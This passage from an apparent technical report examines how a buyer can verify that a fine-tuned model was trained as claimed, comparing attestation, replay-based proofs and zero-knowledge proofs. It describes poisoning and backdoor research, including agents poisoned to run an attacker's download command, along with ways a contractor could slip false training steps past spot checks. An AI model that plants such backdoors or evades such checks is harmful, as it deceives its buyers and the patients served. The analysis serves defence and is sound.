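Refusing quotes from flawed firmware protects future runs only if an update fixes the flaw and the version number in the quote is reliable. This doesn't work against TEE.fail, because the attacked machines were already up to date and there is no safer version to require. The manufacturer can revoke an individual chip's certificate, but only after someone discovers that its key has leaked, which might never happen if the thief uses the key only once or twice.

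Suppose Intel discovers in 2028 that a key has leaked from one of the trainer's chips, and 40 models have records from that chip. Rejecting all 40 would punish honest developers and might force the hospital to stop using a sound model, but accepting them all would let forgeries through. Withdrawing approval from one version of the trainer would achieve little, since a forger can copy any measurement that the certifier still accepts.

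A revocation notice can help by giving the earliest date the theft could have happened, if that date is known. The hospital would then need to show that its record existed before then.

### Dates from a transparency log

A transparency log can supply this evidence. If the trainer logs each record as soon as a run finishes, nobody can later add a backdated record without being noticed. A record logged in 2026 could still be trusted after the discovery of a theft that took place in 2027. The hospital may be able to rely on its own files instead, because it knows when it received the record, but a second hospital that buys the model later would need the log.

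The date of a theft is usually less clear than in this example. A record logged in June 2026 predates the disclosure of DDRop, but the protection was missing from the start, so an attacker could have exploited the gap earlier. A contractor who already has a stolen key can also log a false record on the date of the supposed run. A timestamp therefore rules out forgery after the logging date, but it can't show that the record was true when it was logged.

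Logging checkpoint digests during the run would help more. A forger would have to commit to intermediate weights before knowing which ones an auditor might check. The auditor could then replay a few training steps as a second check that doesn't depend on the chip. The proposal *OVIG* takes this approach and describes hardware attestation as "an important but incomplete trust boundary".

### Putting the machines in someone else's hands

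*TEE Anchor* notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack physically, and proposes that organisations endorse particular machines. Chuang and colleagues suggest checking that a machine is in a secure cloud, or accepting only chips on a list of those known to be in safe places. Several blockchain projects are already adopting these measures.

For a trainer, the certifier could publish the identities of the approved chips alongside the reference values. An independent company would keep the machines in locked racks, inspect the memory modules on arrival and record every visit. The contractor would send in jobs remotely. A key from a second-hand server would be useless, because its chip wouldn't be on the list. To cheat, the contractor would need help from someone inside the data centre.

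Of the available remedies, this one helps the hospital most and costs the least, since its contractor already rents machines in a data centre. It brings back some of the need to trust an operator, which attestation was meant to remove, but bribing a guard and getting past the hardware's protection is harder than doing either alone. Locked racks don't stop the software-only attacks, because the cloud company's administrators can control the host remotely. The custodian would have to install firmware updates quickly, and ideally a different company would administer the host software.

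The list must also apply to the machine that receives the data. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports on research into attested network connections led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden. A client could verify a genuine server and still end up encrypting its data for a malicious one. The researchers tested seven methods for tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The hospital would be exposed to such an attack when it released the decryption key for its records.

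### Evidence from two manufacturers

A buyer could also ask for evidence from two manufacturers, in the hope that an attacker can't break both. Pairing an Intel quote with an NVIDIA token doesn't give this protection, because the two cover different parts of the machine. Chuang and colleagues only had to break the Intel part, because they could borrow a genuine NVIDIA token from elsewhere.

Independent evidence would require doing the same work twice, for example on an Intel server and an AMD server with the same model of GPU. This would double the cost of training, and rounding differences could still produce different weights even if neither server was compromised. Repeating the work is much more practical for steps that should always give the same output. For example, the hospital could have both servers remove patients' names and hash the resulting dataset, then check that the hashes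 match.

Intel's and AMD's protections can also fail together, because both companies' server TEEs use deterministic memory encryption and neither checks that data in memory is current. Someone who can install an interposer in one server can probably reach the other if it is in the same room, so the second machine should be in a different company's data centre.

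## Proofs of training that do not need trusted hardware

The hospital would not have to worry about broken chip security if the contractor had another way to prove that the weights came from the agreed code and data. The contractor could save intermediate states of the training run so that someone else could replay a few steps and compare the results. It could also produce a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically, without revealing private inputs, that a computation ran correctly. A compromise is to keep a TEE but use it only to check an ordinary GPU's work.

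### Proof-of-learning

Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning in 2021. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, together with the batches and settings needed to continue from each point. The verifier picks a few intervals, repeats the updates from the saved weights and compares the result with the next saved weights. Three passes over the hospital's 50,000 records in batches of 32 take 4,689 steps. If the contractor saved the weights every 100 steps, there would be 47 intervals, and the hospital could replay three of them on a rented GPU.

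Different chips round differently, so the verifier has to accept a small distance between the two sets of weights. Proof-of-learning measures this distance with a single number, so a large change to one weight can give the same result as tiny rounding errors across many. Suppose rounding puts 10,000 weights off by 0.001 each. The usual distance, the square root of the summed squares, is 0.1. An attacker who changes only one weight, by 0.1, produces the same distance.

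*OVIG* tested how much an attacker could do within this tolerance. The test used 100 inputs that a model answered correctly by a narrow margin. At each step, the attacker pushed towards the second-most-likely answer as strongly as the check allowed. The table shows how many of the targeted answers changed.

| Model | Weights saved every step | Every 10 steps | Every 100 steps | Every 2,000 steps |
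|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (text) | 2% | 4% | 5% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B (text) | 0% | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| ResNet-152 (images) | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Longer intervals help the attacker because rounding differences grow even in honest training, so the verifier has to loosen the check. These results come from a competing proposal that rebuilt only the distance check, so they may not reflect how the full 2021 system would perform.

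### Comparing gradients

*OVIG* compares gradients instead of measuring the distance between weights. A gradient gives, for each weight, how the loss responds to a small change in that weight. A committee replays an interval, then uses the same batch to compute the gradient at its own weights and at the trainer's claimed weights. It checks that half of the differences between the two gradients are below one limit, 90% are below another, and so on. The limits come from honest runs on ten types of GPU, with a safety factor of three.

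When training ends, the trainer publishes a Merkle root of all its saved states on a blockchain. A random value then selects the intervals that the committee will check, so the trainer cannot prepare only those intervals. The trainer also pays a deposit, which it can lose if any selected interval fails.

In the tests, the committee's check caught every attacked interval when the trainer skipped a tenth of each batch, reused old gradients, secretly used 16-bit arithmetic or altered the input. The targeted attack changed 86% of the chosen answers on Qwen3-4B without the check and none with it. The check rejected at most 0.433% of honest work with unchanged settings, and at most 1.1% when the researchers reused the limits for a different dataset.

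The researchers estimated costs for a million-step run that trains a 24.9-million-parameter part of Qwen3-4B. Saving the state every 2,000 steps would take 46 GiB of storage, compared with about 91 TiB for saving every step. If the committee replayed 5% of the intervals, or 25 of 500, the total extra computation would be 14.3%, and the committee would have a 5% chance of finding a single false interval.

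The deposit is meant to make up for these odds. In the same example, the required deposit is about $493 when the committee replays 5% of the intervals and $2,436 when it replays 1%. Deposits of this size could deter a contractor who wants to save on GPU time. But the deposit also has to outweigh anything else the contractor could gain by cheating, and nobody knows what a backdoor in a hospital's model is worth to an attacker.

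The committee also needs the training data, and *OVIG* offers no privacy during an audit. The hospital could act as its own committee because it already has the patient records. A second hospital that bought the model could not do this and would have to trust the first hospital's result.

### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma avoid sharing the data by replaying steps on the trainer's own machine. Because the replay uses the same chip, rounding differences are much less of a problem too. Their system, Training Witnesses, works as follows:

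1. The software extracts the compiled program for one training step and records its hash. It also measures the program's size, since a large program could have undeclared training data hidden inside it.
2. Before each step, it records a sketch (a compact summary) of the weights, a hash of the update rule's running averages and hashes of the batch. After the step, it records a new sketch and a new hash of the running averages.
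3. It adds the hash of the previous log entry and signs the new one. Each signing key works for only one entry, so nobody can use a later key to rewrite an earlier entry.
4. It derives a random number from the log and a single-use value, which the software also generates. In the main tests, this number selected 1% of the steps for replay.
5. For a selected step, it restores the old weights, runs the recorded program again and compares the results.

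The trainer must commit to a step's result before learning whether the software will replay it. The verifier allows only one attempt for each single-use value and rejects any run that the trainer abandons. These rules are meant to stop the trainer from restarting until the software happens to replay none of the false steps.

Copying and hashing 16 gigabytes of weights at every step would be very slow, so the software hashes a much smaller sketch, made by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed, narrow matrix of random numbers. In a toy example, a row has four weights, 3, 1, 4 and 2, each multiplied by 0.5, and the products sum to 5. Changing the 3 to a 4 raises the sum to 5.5, which reveals the change. To hide it, the attacker would also have to change another weight, for example by lowering the 1 to 0. With more such sums per row, the attacker would have to alter more weights to hide a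 change, at least 42 if there are 41 sums.

The verifier doesn't need a GPU. It reads the log on one processor core, checks the signatures and replay results, and applies the sketch to the delivered weights. It can also look up whether a passage was in the training data. These lookups are useful for public text but risky for patient records, because someone could guess a record and check whether it was used, as with an unsalted digest.

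Liu and Sharma tested language models with 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters. For the largest model, which was split across two GPUs, the system increased running time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

The weak point is that the contractor controls the machine that does the replay, and could fake the comparison and sign a false result. To prevent this, the fast version, which produced these figures, uses an obfuscated program that hides its keys in deliberately scrambled code. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot imitate this program, copy its code or alter it without breaking the log. In a test, an AI coding agent failed to forge a log in eight hours, but they did not commission a full professional security audit and don't claim that the program is completely secure.

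Trusting the obfuscation is probably a bigger assumption than trusting a chip. A contractor needs an interposer and access to the machine to extract keys from a server, but it would have its own copy of the obfuscated program and could study it for months. Liu and Sharma also describe a version that replaces the obfuscated program with a zkVM, which runs a program and produces a zero-knowledge proof that it ran correctly. This version doesn't rely on obfuscation, but the reported speeds don't apply to it.

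### The chance of catching a false step

Spot checks work well against widespread cheating and poorly against a few false steps. If each step has a probability p of being checked, independently of the others, the chance that all k false steps escape is (1 − p)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

| False steps (k) | 1% of steps checked (p = 0.01) | 5% of steps checked (p = 0.05) |
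|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 8 | 7.7% | 33.7% |
| 69 | 50% | 97.1% |
| 300 | 95.1% | Over 99.9% |

A contractor that left out 30,000 of the hospital's records would falsify thousands of steps and would almost certainly be caught. A backdoor might require falsifying far fewer steps. Suppose an insider adds 250 poisoned records and the software checks 1% of steps. The chance of detection is 92% if the records are spread over 250 batches, but only 7.7% if they are packed into eight batches of 32. To raise the chance in the second case to 95%, the software would have to replay about 31% of all steps.

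Liu and Sharma report detecting data tampering with near certainty at levels that earlier research found sufficient for poisoning. But they spread their attacks evenly over the run, so their results don't show whether an attack packed into a small part of it would be detected. Such an attack might be less effective, though, because thousands of honest steps could weaken the backdoor.

The formula also assumes that replaying a false step always exposes it. Training Witnesses compares only the sketches, the running averages and one randomly chosen weight. In the worst case, an attacker alters 42 weights in a way that the sketch misses. In a model with 8 billion weights, the randomly chosen one has about a 1 in 190 million chance of being among them, so the mathematical guarantee provides almost no assurance for that step.

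Experiments are more encouraging. Liu and Sharma altered a 100-million-parameter model to change its output on chosen texts, optimising the changes to evade the sketch. The sketch detected every altered model they reported.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof covers every step instead of a sample. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the prover first rewrites the computation as equations over a finite field. The prover then commits to the weights, the data and all intermediate values, and shows, without revealing them, that they satisfy the equations. The proof would show the hospital that the contractor knows a dataset with the agreed digest, and that running the agreed procedure on that dataset and the named base model produces the delivered weights.

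Much of the work consists of proving that long sums are correct, because each entry in a product of two matrices is a sum. A method called sumcheck does this in short rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random challenge, and the prover's answer halves the remaining problem. A sum of 4,096 (2^12) terms therefore takes 12 rounds. A prover that starts with a false total is extremely unlikely to give answers that fit all the challenges.

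The proof doesn't depend on a chip manufacturer, a committee or an obfuscated program, and the verifier can check it in milliseconds to seconds. However, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the verifier needs to know the training procedure to check such a proof. That could be a problem for a contractor that wants to keep its method secret.

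The main obstacle is the computing time needed to produce the proof. *zkDL* (2023), which describes itself as the first zero-knowledge proof for deep learning training, takes just under a second to prove each update to a model with 10 million parameters, according to Liu and Sharma. The hospital's model is 800 times as large. Newer systems handle bigger models by proving only LoRA fine-tuning, which changes just a small adapter. Xia and colleagues list one, VeriLoRA, which takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove a single step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

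At that rate, the hospital's 4,689 steps would take roughly 7 to 14 days to prove on one GPU, although the batch size would affect this. PAL\*M fine-tuned a model of similar size in under four and a half hours, including attestation. Two weeks might be acceptable for a model that the hospital will use for years, if LoRA is good enough. But with a thousandfold slowdown in original training, the 29.5-day run by Donaghy and colleagues would take about 80 years on the same GPUs.

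Proofs are slow partly because GPUs are built for arithmetic on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, whereas some proof systems use numbers about 256 bits long. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues report that proving one LoRA step for a 7-billion-parameter model allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The work fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

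*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports much faster proofs. Its system proves each LoRA step and combines the proofs into one of about 4 megabytes. Proving a step took 16.8 or 31.2 seconds, depending on the adapter's size, and checking the final proof took less than 200 milliseconds. The proof also covers limits on the data, such as a maximum share of medical examples. The system replaces some functions with approximations, which raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting text, by 2% to 3%.

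These speeds need independent confirmation. Xia and colleagues list the size of the base model as "not reported", so it isn't clear what size of model the speeds apply to. The run lengths are also inconsistent. One pass over 200,000 examples in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps, but Akgül and colleagues give 10,000 steps for one pass in their figures for combining proofs.

Proofs take less computation if they leave out the training steps. Xia and colleagues describe zkLLMPoT, a system that proves a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chooses. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the main operations of one check take 131 seconds, however long the training lasted. But this is only a property claim about the finished model, so a model trained on the wrong records could still pass.

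### A TEE that checks an ordinary GPU

Many GPUs in use, including the A100 that AICert used, have no confidential mode. Training entirely in a CPU TEE would take far too long. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an ordinary GPU for the heavy arithmetic and a CPU TEE to check samples of it.

The system is designed for differentially private training, which limits how much any one record can affect the model. At each step, the GPU computes a gradient for every record, shrinks those that exceed a fixed length, and adds all the gradients together. The TEE adds random noise to the total and updates the weights, which it keeps in protected memory. It also recomputes a random selection of the GPU's results.

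A company might try to cheat because noise makes its model less accurate. For example, it could secretly train a second model without noise, then send the TEE false gradients that steer the certified model towards the secret one. Ge and colleagues tried such attacks and found that fewer than 50 false steps gave the company little or no benefit and caused no measurable extra leakage of personal data. On the language-model tasks, 50 steps were between 0.33% and 0.89% of the run. They set the system to catch more frequent cheating and accept that it may miss rarer attempts.

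The CPU and the GPU round differently, so the TEE has to tolerate small discrepancies. A dishonest company could hide small changes inside that tolerance at every step, so the system keeps a running total of the discrepancies it finds and limits that total.

The overhead was 4.4% to 14.9% compared with the same private training on an unprotected GPU. Running everything in the CPU's TEE took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long on the language-model tasks.

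This system would suit a regulator better than the hospital group. The GPU handles the records without protection, so the machine's operator could read them. The argument that a few false steps do little harm also depends on limiting each record's gradient, which ordinary fine-tuning does not do. The buyer still has to trust the CPU's TEE, which someone with physical access to the server may be able to break.

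### How the methods compare

The attested-training column is based on PAL\*M, and the zero-knowledge column on VeriLoRA.

| | Attested training | *OVIG* | Training Witnesses | Zero-knowledge proof | CPU TEE with ordinary GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the buyer must trust | Intel, NVIDIA and the certifier | A majority of the committee, and the deposit | An obfuscated program on the trainer's machine | The cryptography and the proof software | The CPU's maker and the checking program |
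| Extra cost to the trainer | 1.4% for fine-tuning, on top of the cost of TDX | 14.3%, including the committee's work | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | About 1,000 times the computation | 4.4% to 14.9% |
| Verifier's work | Checks a quote and some digests | Replays 5% of the run | Reads a long log | Checks a short proof | Checks the TEE's evidence |
| Who can see the data | Only the attested software | The trainer and the committee | The trainer; others can test guesses | The trainer | The trainer and the GPU's operator |
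| Largest model tested | 8 billion parameters | 4 billion, training only part of it | 2.02 billion | 13 billion, training only an adapter | Language models, with private training only |
| Is one altered step caught? | Yes, if the hardware and code are sound | 5% chance | At most about 1% chance | Almost certainly | Probably not |

Only attested training keeps the records hidden from the party running the machine. A zero-knowledge proof hides them from the verifier, but the contractor still needs the data to train the model and produce the proof. This may matter more than the differences in cost to a hospital that doesn't want the contractor or the cloud company's staff to read its records.

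The hospital could still use replay to guard against a stolen attestation key. The trainer would save its state every 100 steps and log the digests, and the hospital would replay three of the 47 intervals using gradient limits like those in *OVIG*. A contractor that had trained on only 20,000 shuffled records and forged the quote would have no genuine states from training on the full dataset, so nearly any interval the hospital picked should expose it. A backdoor planted in eight consecutive steps would probably escape detection, because they would fall within one or two of the 47 intervals.

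## What a true record does not say about the model

If all five premises hold, including that the chips were genuine and nobody interfered, the hospital group can be certain that a known program turned the named base model and the 50,000 records into the weights on its server. It still doesn't know whether the model is safe to use. Signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness either, according to CoSAI, because these depend on the training process and the data. A contractor, or anyone who supplied an input, can therefore deliver a harmful model with an accurate record.

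### Poisoned data

The trainer hashes a malicious record the same way it hashes a genuine one. If an attacker adds false records to the dataset before the hospital and the contractor agree on its digest, every later check will pass.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many malicious documents an attacker needs to poison a language model. The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

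250 documents were enough at every model size, but 100 were not. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The hospital therefore can't rely on having many genuine records to dilute a few hundred false ones.

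Gibberish is a fairly mild harm, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor survives the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous backdoor from pretraining through that later training in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They trained three models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. The most effective poison was ordinary prose, such as a note about a software fix, stating that a certain kind of file path calls for a certain command. That command downloads and runs a script of the attacker's choice.

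When such a path appeared in a request, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts, and the smallest did so for 13.1%. Allowing 32 attempts inflates the result, since a success rate of about 8% per attempt would be enough to reach 92.7%. The attack also used about 100 million poisoned tokens, roughly 240 times as many as in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. The attack on the largest model still sometimes worked with 500,000 poisoned tokens.

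Other evidence suggests that later training can weaken poison more in larger models. The attack in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) used public discussion pages to make models prefer one answer over another. After instruction tuning, a 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the effect, but models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. The two experiments used different kinds of poison and fairly small models, so it's unclear which trend would hold for the hospital's base model.

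The obvious defence is to inspect the data, which is feasible for the 50,000 fine-tuning records. If 250 of them are false, a random sample of 500 has about a 92% chance of including at least one. The reviewer still has to recognise it, which is hard if it is a plausible discharge summary rather than gibberish. Inspection is much less practical for the base model's training text. If documents average 1,000 tokens, its 260 billion tokens amount to 260 million documents. If 250 of those were false, a reviewer would have to sample about 2.6 million to have the same chance of including one.

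A defender who already has examples of the trigger is in a much better position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. A training procedure that installs such a rule does so by learning it from those examples, so someone with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the rule. Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule was simple enough to learn, the backdoored models applied it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93%. When it was too hard to learn, neither did better than chance. The result doesn't help the hospital find its first examples of the trigger.

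### Backdoors in the code and the random numbers

The contractor could also put the backdoor in its training script. For example, one line could change the recommended dose in every training example that mentions a certain ward. The record would still contain the script's true digest. A careful reader of the script could find such a line, and a trainer that runs only approved recipes would never execute it.

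Random numbers are harder to inspect. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that an attacker can plant a backdoor while running the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, by tampering only with the random numbers. Their proof covers a method called random Fourier features. Suppose that the hospital's small readmission model uses this method and predicts "likely" or "unlikely" from the sign of

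Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Here x is a patient's test results, the gᵢ and bᵢ are random numbers that never change, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. The attacker chooses a secret vector k and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to a patient's results then moves every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign. If three weighted terms were 0.5, 0.8 and −0.3, their sum would change from 1.0 to −1.0, and the prediction from "likely" to "unlikely".

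Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test can distinguish this model from an honest one, even with full access to the weights, the training data and the random numbers. Like much of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) contrasts this with the weaker "black-box" guarantee, which applies only to an auditor who can query the model but not see inside it.

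Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a black-box result that applies to any classifier. The attacker adds a routine that checks digital signatures and changes the output when an input contains a valid one. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. The result assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, somebody has to add the routine, and an approved training recipe would not include that step.

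These results don't show that anyone can hide such a backdoor in the hospital's 8-billion-parameter model by running an approved recipe. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the white-box proof covers only single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution, and that an extension to language models relies on a form of program obfuscation that is still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that the secret in the lattice-based construction gives its owner no real advantage, because others can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well.

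But Bogdanov and colleagues also built a stronger backdoor, which works in deeper networks if the first layer is random, fixed and strongly compresses its input. The attacker changes only how that layer's random numbers are drawn, and no test can reliably detect the change, however much computing power it uses. Someone who knows the secret behind the change can alter an input substantially while barely changing the output, so a very different scan could produce nearly the same result.

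Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply the random numbers, that the trainer could prove it drew them correctly, or that several independent servers could generate them together. The first option takes little extra work with a certified trainer, which can derive every random number from a short seed chosen by the hospital, using a generator approved by the certifier. If the generator is cryptographically strong, even a contractor who chose the seed could not feasibly find one that produces the numbers it wanted. The trainer should refuse a file of supposedly random starting weights, because someone could have tampered with them even if the file's digest is correct, and perhaps no inspection would reveal the tampering.

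This protects only the contractor's run. The base model's developer drew its own random numbers, and the hospital can't assume that fine-tuning will remove a backdoor from the base model. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into an equivalent one that further gradient-based training does not change.

A model may be exploitable even if nobody manipulated its training data or random numbers. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), every trained network contains internal directions that an attacker who finds them can use to cause chosen errors.

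### Weights made elsewhere

The contractor might not train anything. It could put finished weights in its container image, along with a script that reads all 50,000 records, keeps the GPU busy for a few hours and then writes out those weights. The digests of the container, the dataset and the output would all be correct, and it would be true that this process, run on these inputs, produced this file. But the record wouldn't show where the weights came from.

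The "execution sandbox" that Chaudhuri and colleagues describe would not prevent this, because the container is a declared input. Passing weights through is also more dangerous than poisoning data, because the contractor can make the weights however it likes. It can write a cryptographic backdoor directly into them, and Kaneko's result does not apply to backdoors of that kind.

A certified trainer could block this with a few rules:

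- As in PAL\*M, the contractor may only choose from a fixed list of training functions, and its files may not contain code.
- The starting weights must match the digest in the contract or come from the trainer's own random-number generator.
- An adapter or a saved checkpoint needs a training record of its own, because it can also contain ready-made weights.
- Anything else the contractor supplies, such as the settings, must be short enough for someone to read.

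A limit on the size of the contractor's code would be simpler but much weaker. A one-megabyte script can't hold 16 gigabytes of weights, but it can easily hold a small edit to the model. One kind of edit to a matrix with 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns needs only one number per row and one per column, or 18,432 numbers, which take up about 37 kilobytes at two bytes each. Chaudhuri and colleagues mention a demonstration in which targeted changes made a popular model spread misinformation.

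Even with approved functions, the contractor could name its own finished model as the base model and set the size of each update to zero. The hospital would catch this when it compared the record with the contract.

None of these rules covers distillation, in which one model learns from another model's answers. If the contractor added 20,000 synthetic records written by an undisclosed model, the training would be real, but some of the trained model's behaviour would come from that model. The hospital's contract excludes additional records, but a buyer who allows them should ask for a record of how they were made.

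### One record from many runs

An accurate record of one run doesn't show how many other models the contractor trained. Suppose it trains 20 with different seeds, tests each on 500 clinical questions and delivers the one with the highest score. If every model would answer 89% of such questions correctly in the long run, chance would typically move each score by about 1.4 percentage points. The best of 20 independent scores would then average about 91.6%. Models trained on the same data make many of the same mistakes, so the best score would in practice exceed 89% by less.

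The contractor might also select for something the hospital doesn't want. Suppose one seed in 20 produces a model that recommends a certain drug unusually often, and the drug's manufacturer is paying the contractor. If the contractor does 20 runs with different seeds, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one such model.

A contractor could train a model with 20 different seeds and report only the best result. A log of every run on the certified trainer would reveal the other 19, unless the contractor tried the seeds on ordinary GPUs and used the certified trainer only for the best one. To prevent this, the trainer could draw the seed itself after the contractor has committed to the data and settings. The contractor could still use earlier experiments to learn which settings tend to work, which is a normal part of development, but not to pick a seed. The log would still be needed to check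 whether the contractor had requested several certified runs and kept the best.

An attested evaluation helps prevent the exaggerated score. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest running a model's tests in a TEE and signing the result. The hospital could send encrypted questions to a TEE that hashes the delivered weights, runs the test and signs the score together with the digest. The contractor would never see the questions, so it could not use them to choose a model or add them to the training data. The contractor also could not test one model and deliver another.

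Such a test would probably miss a backdoor with a secret trigger. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned agents never issued the malicious command on a standard set of shell tasks. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks before agent training, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

### Changes after the record

A record of quantization can show that an approved program converted the right file, but the smaller model may still behave differently from the original. For example, four weights of 0.4, each multiplied by an input of 1, add up to 1.6, but they add up to 0 if the program rounds each weight to the nearest whole number. Real methods round much more finely, and Chaudhuri and colleagues write that the lost precision is too small to cause wrong predictions. That is reasonable for a model trained honestly, but an attacker who knew the rounding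 rule in advance could choose weights whose rounding errors all push the output in the same direction. The hospital should therefore evaluate the quantized file as well as the original.

Other changes don't alter the weights. A system prompt is the instructions that the software places before every user's question. If the contractor hosts the model, the contractor could add a line to this prompt telling the model to favour a certain drug, and the digest of the weights would still match the record. Changing the documents that the software retrieves, or loading an adapter when the model starts, could have a similar effect.

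If the hospital runs the model itself, it controls all of these. CoSAI recommends checking the signature again just before loading the model into memory, which would catch a file swapped since the earlier check. If the contractor runs the model, the hospital would need hardware evidence for the answers as well as the training. PAL\*M's record of a single answer covers the prompt, but someone must still compare the system prompt with the agreed text.

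### Tracing a fault after an incident

A true record is most useful once something has gone wrong. Suppose one of the five clinics discovers that an intruder added 250 false records to the data it sent. The hospital group can search its training records for the digest of that data and find every model that used it. The search has to follow the whole chain, because the cleaned dataset and the quantized model have their own digests. Without these records, the hospital group would have to suspect every model it had trained or bought since the intrusion.

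The same method works for faulty software. Chaudhuri and colleagues give the example of a bug in one of a training framework's mathematical operations. A container's digest identifies the image but not the libraries inside it, so the trainer's operator also needs to keep a list of each image's contents. A program can depend on faulty code indirectly, as with Log4Shell, a flaw in a common logging library that affected programs through as many as twelve layers of other software. If an image's list includes the faulty software, engineers know to examine the models trained with that image, though a model's training may never have used the faulty operation.

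Someone may want to know whether a model was trained on a single record, as when a patient asks about their own file. A digest of the whole dataset can't be used to check this without the dataset itself. In 2024 Google was still deciding whether to record only a dataset's address or to hash every example so that someone could look up a single one. A Merkle tree with salted entries would allow such a lookup.

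The record also helps to settle who is responsible, as long as the hospital knows who supplied each input:

| What investigators find | Relevant part of the record | Who has to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| False records in the agreed dataset | The dataset's digest and the data preparation record | The clinic that supplied them, or whoever prepared the data |
| A backdoor in the base model | The base model's digest | The base model's developer |
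| A loophole in the trainer | The measurements in the quote | The trainer's developer and the certifier |
| Settings that differ from the contract | The external parameters | The contractor |

The record can't show whether any of them acted deliberately. A clinic may have sent false records because an intruder planted them.

A true record mainly helps an auditor by shortening the list of things to examine. It rules out undeclared inputs, altered code and swapped files, so only the declared inputs and the trainer's published code remain to be checked. In the hospital's case, one person can read the settings in a few minutes and a small team can review the 50,000 records, but nobody can review the base model's training text by hand. If the team finds poisoned records, it may be able to use Kaneko's method to recover the trigger rule, then search the hospital's logs for patients whose data matched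 it.
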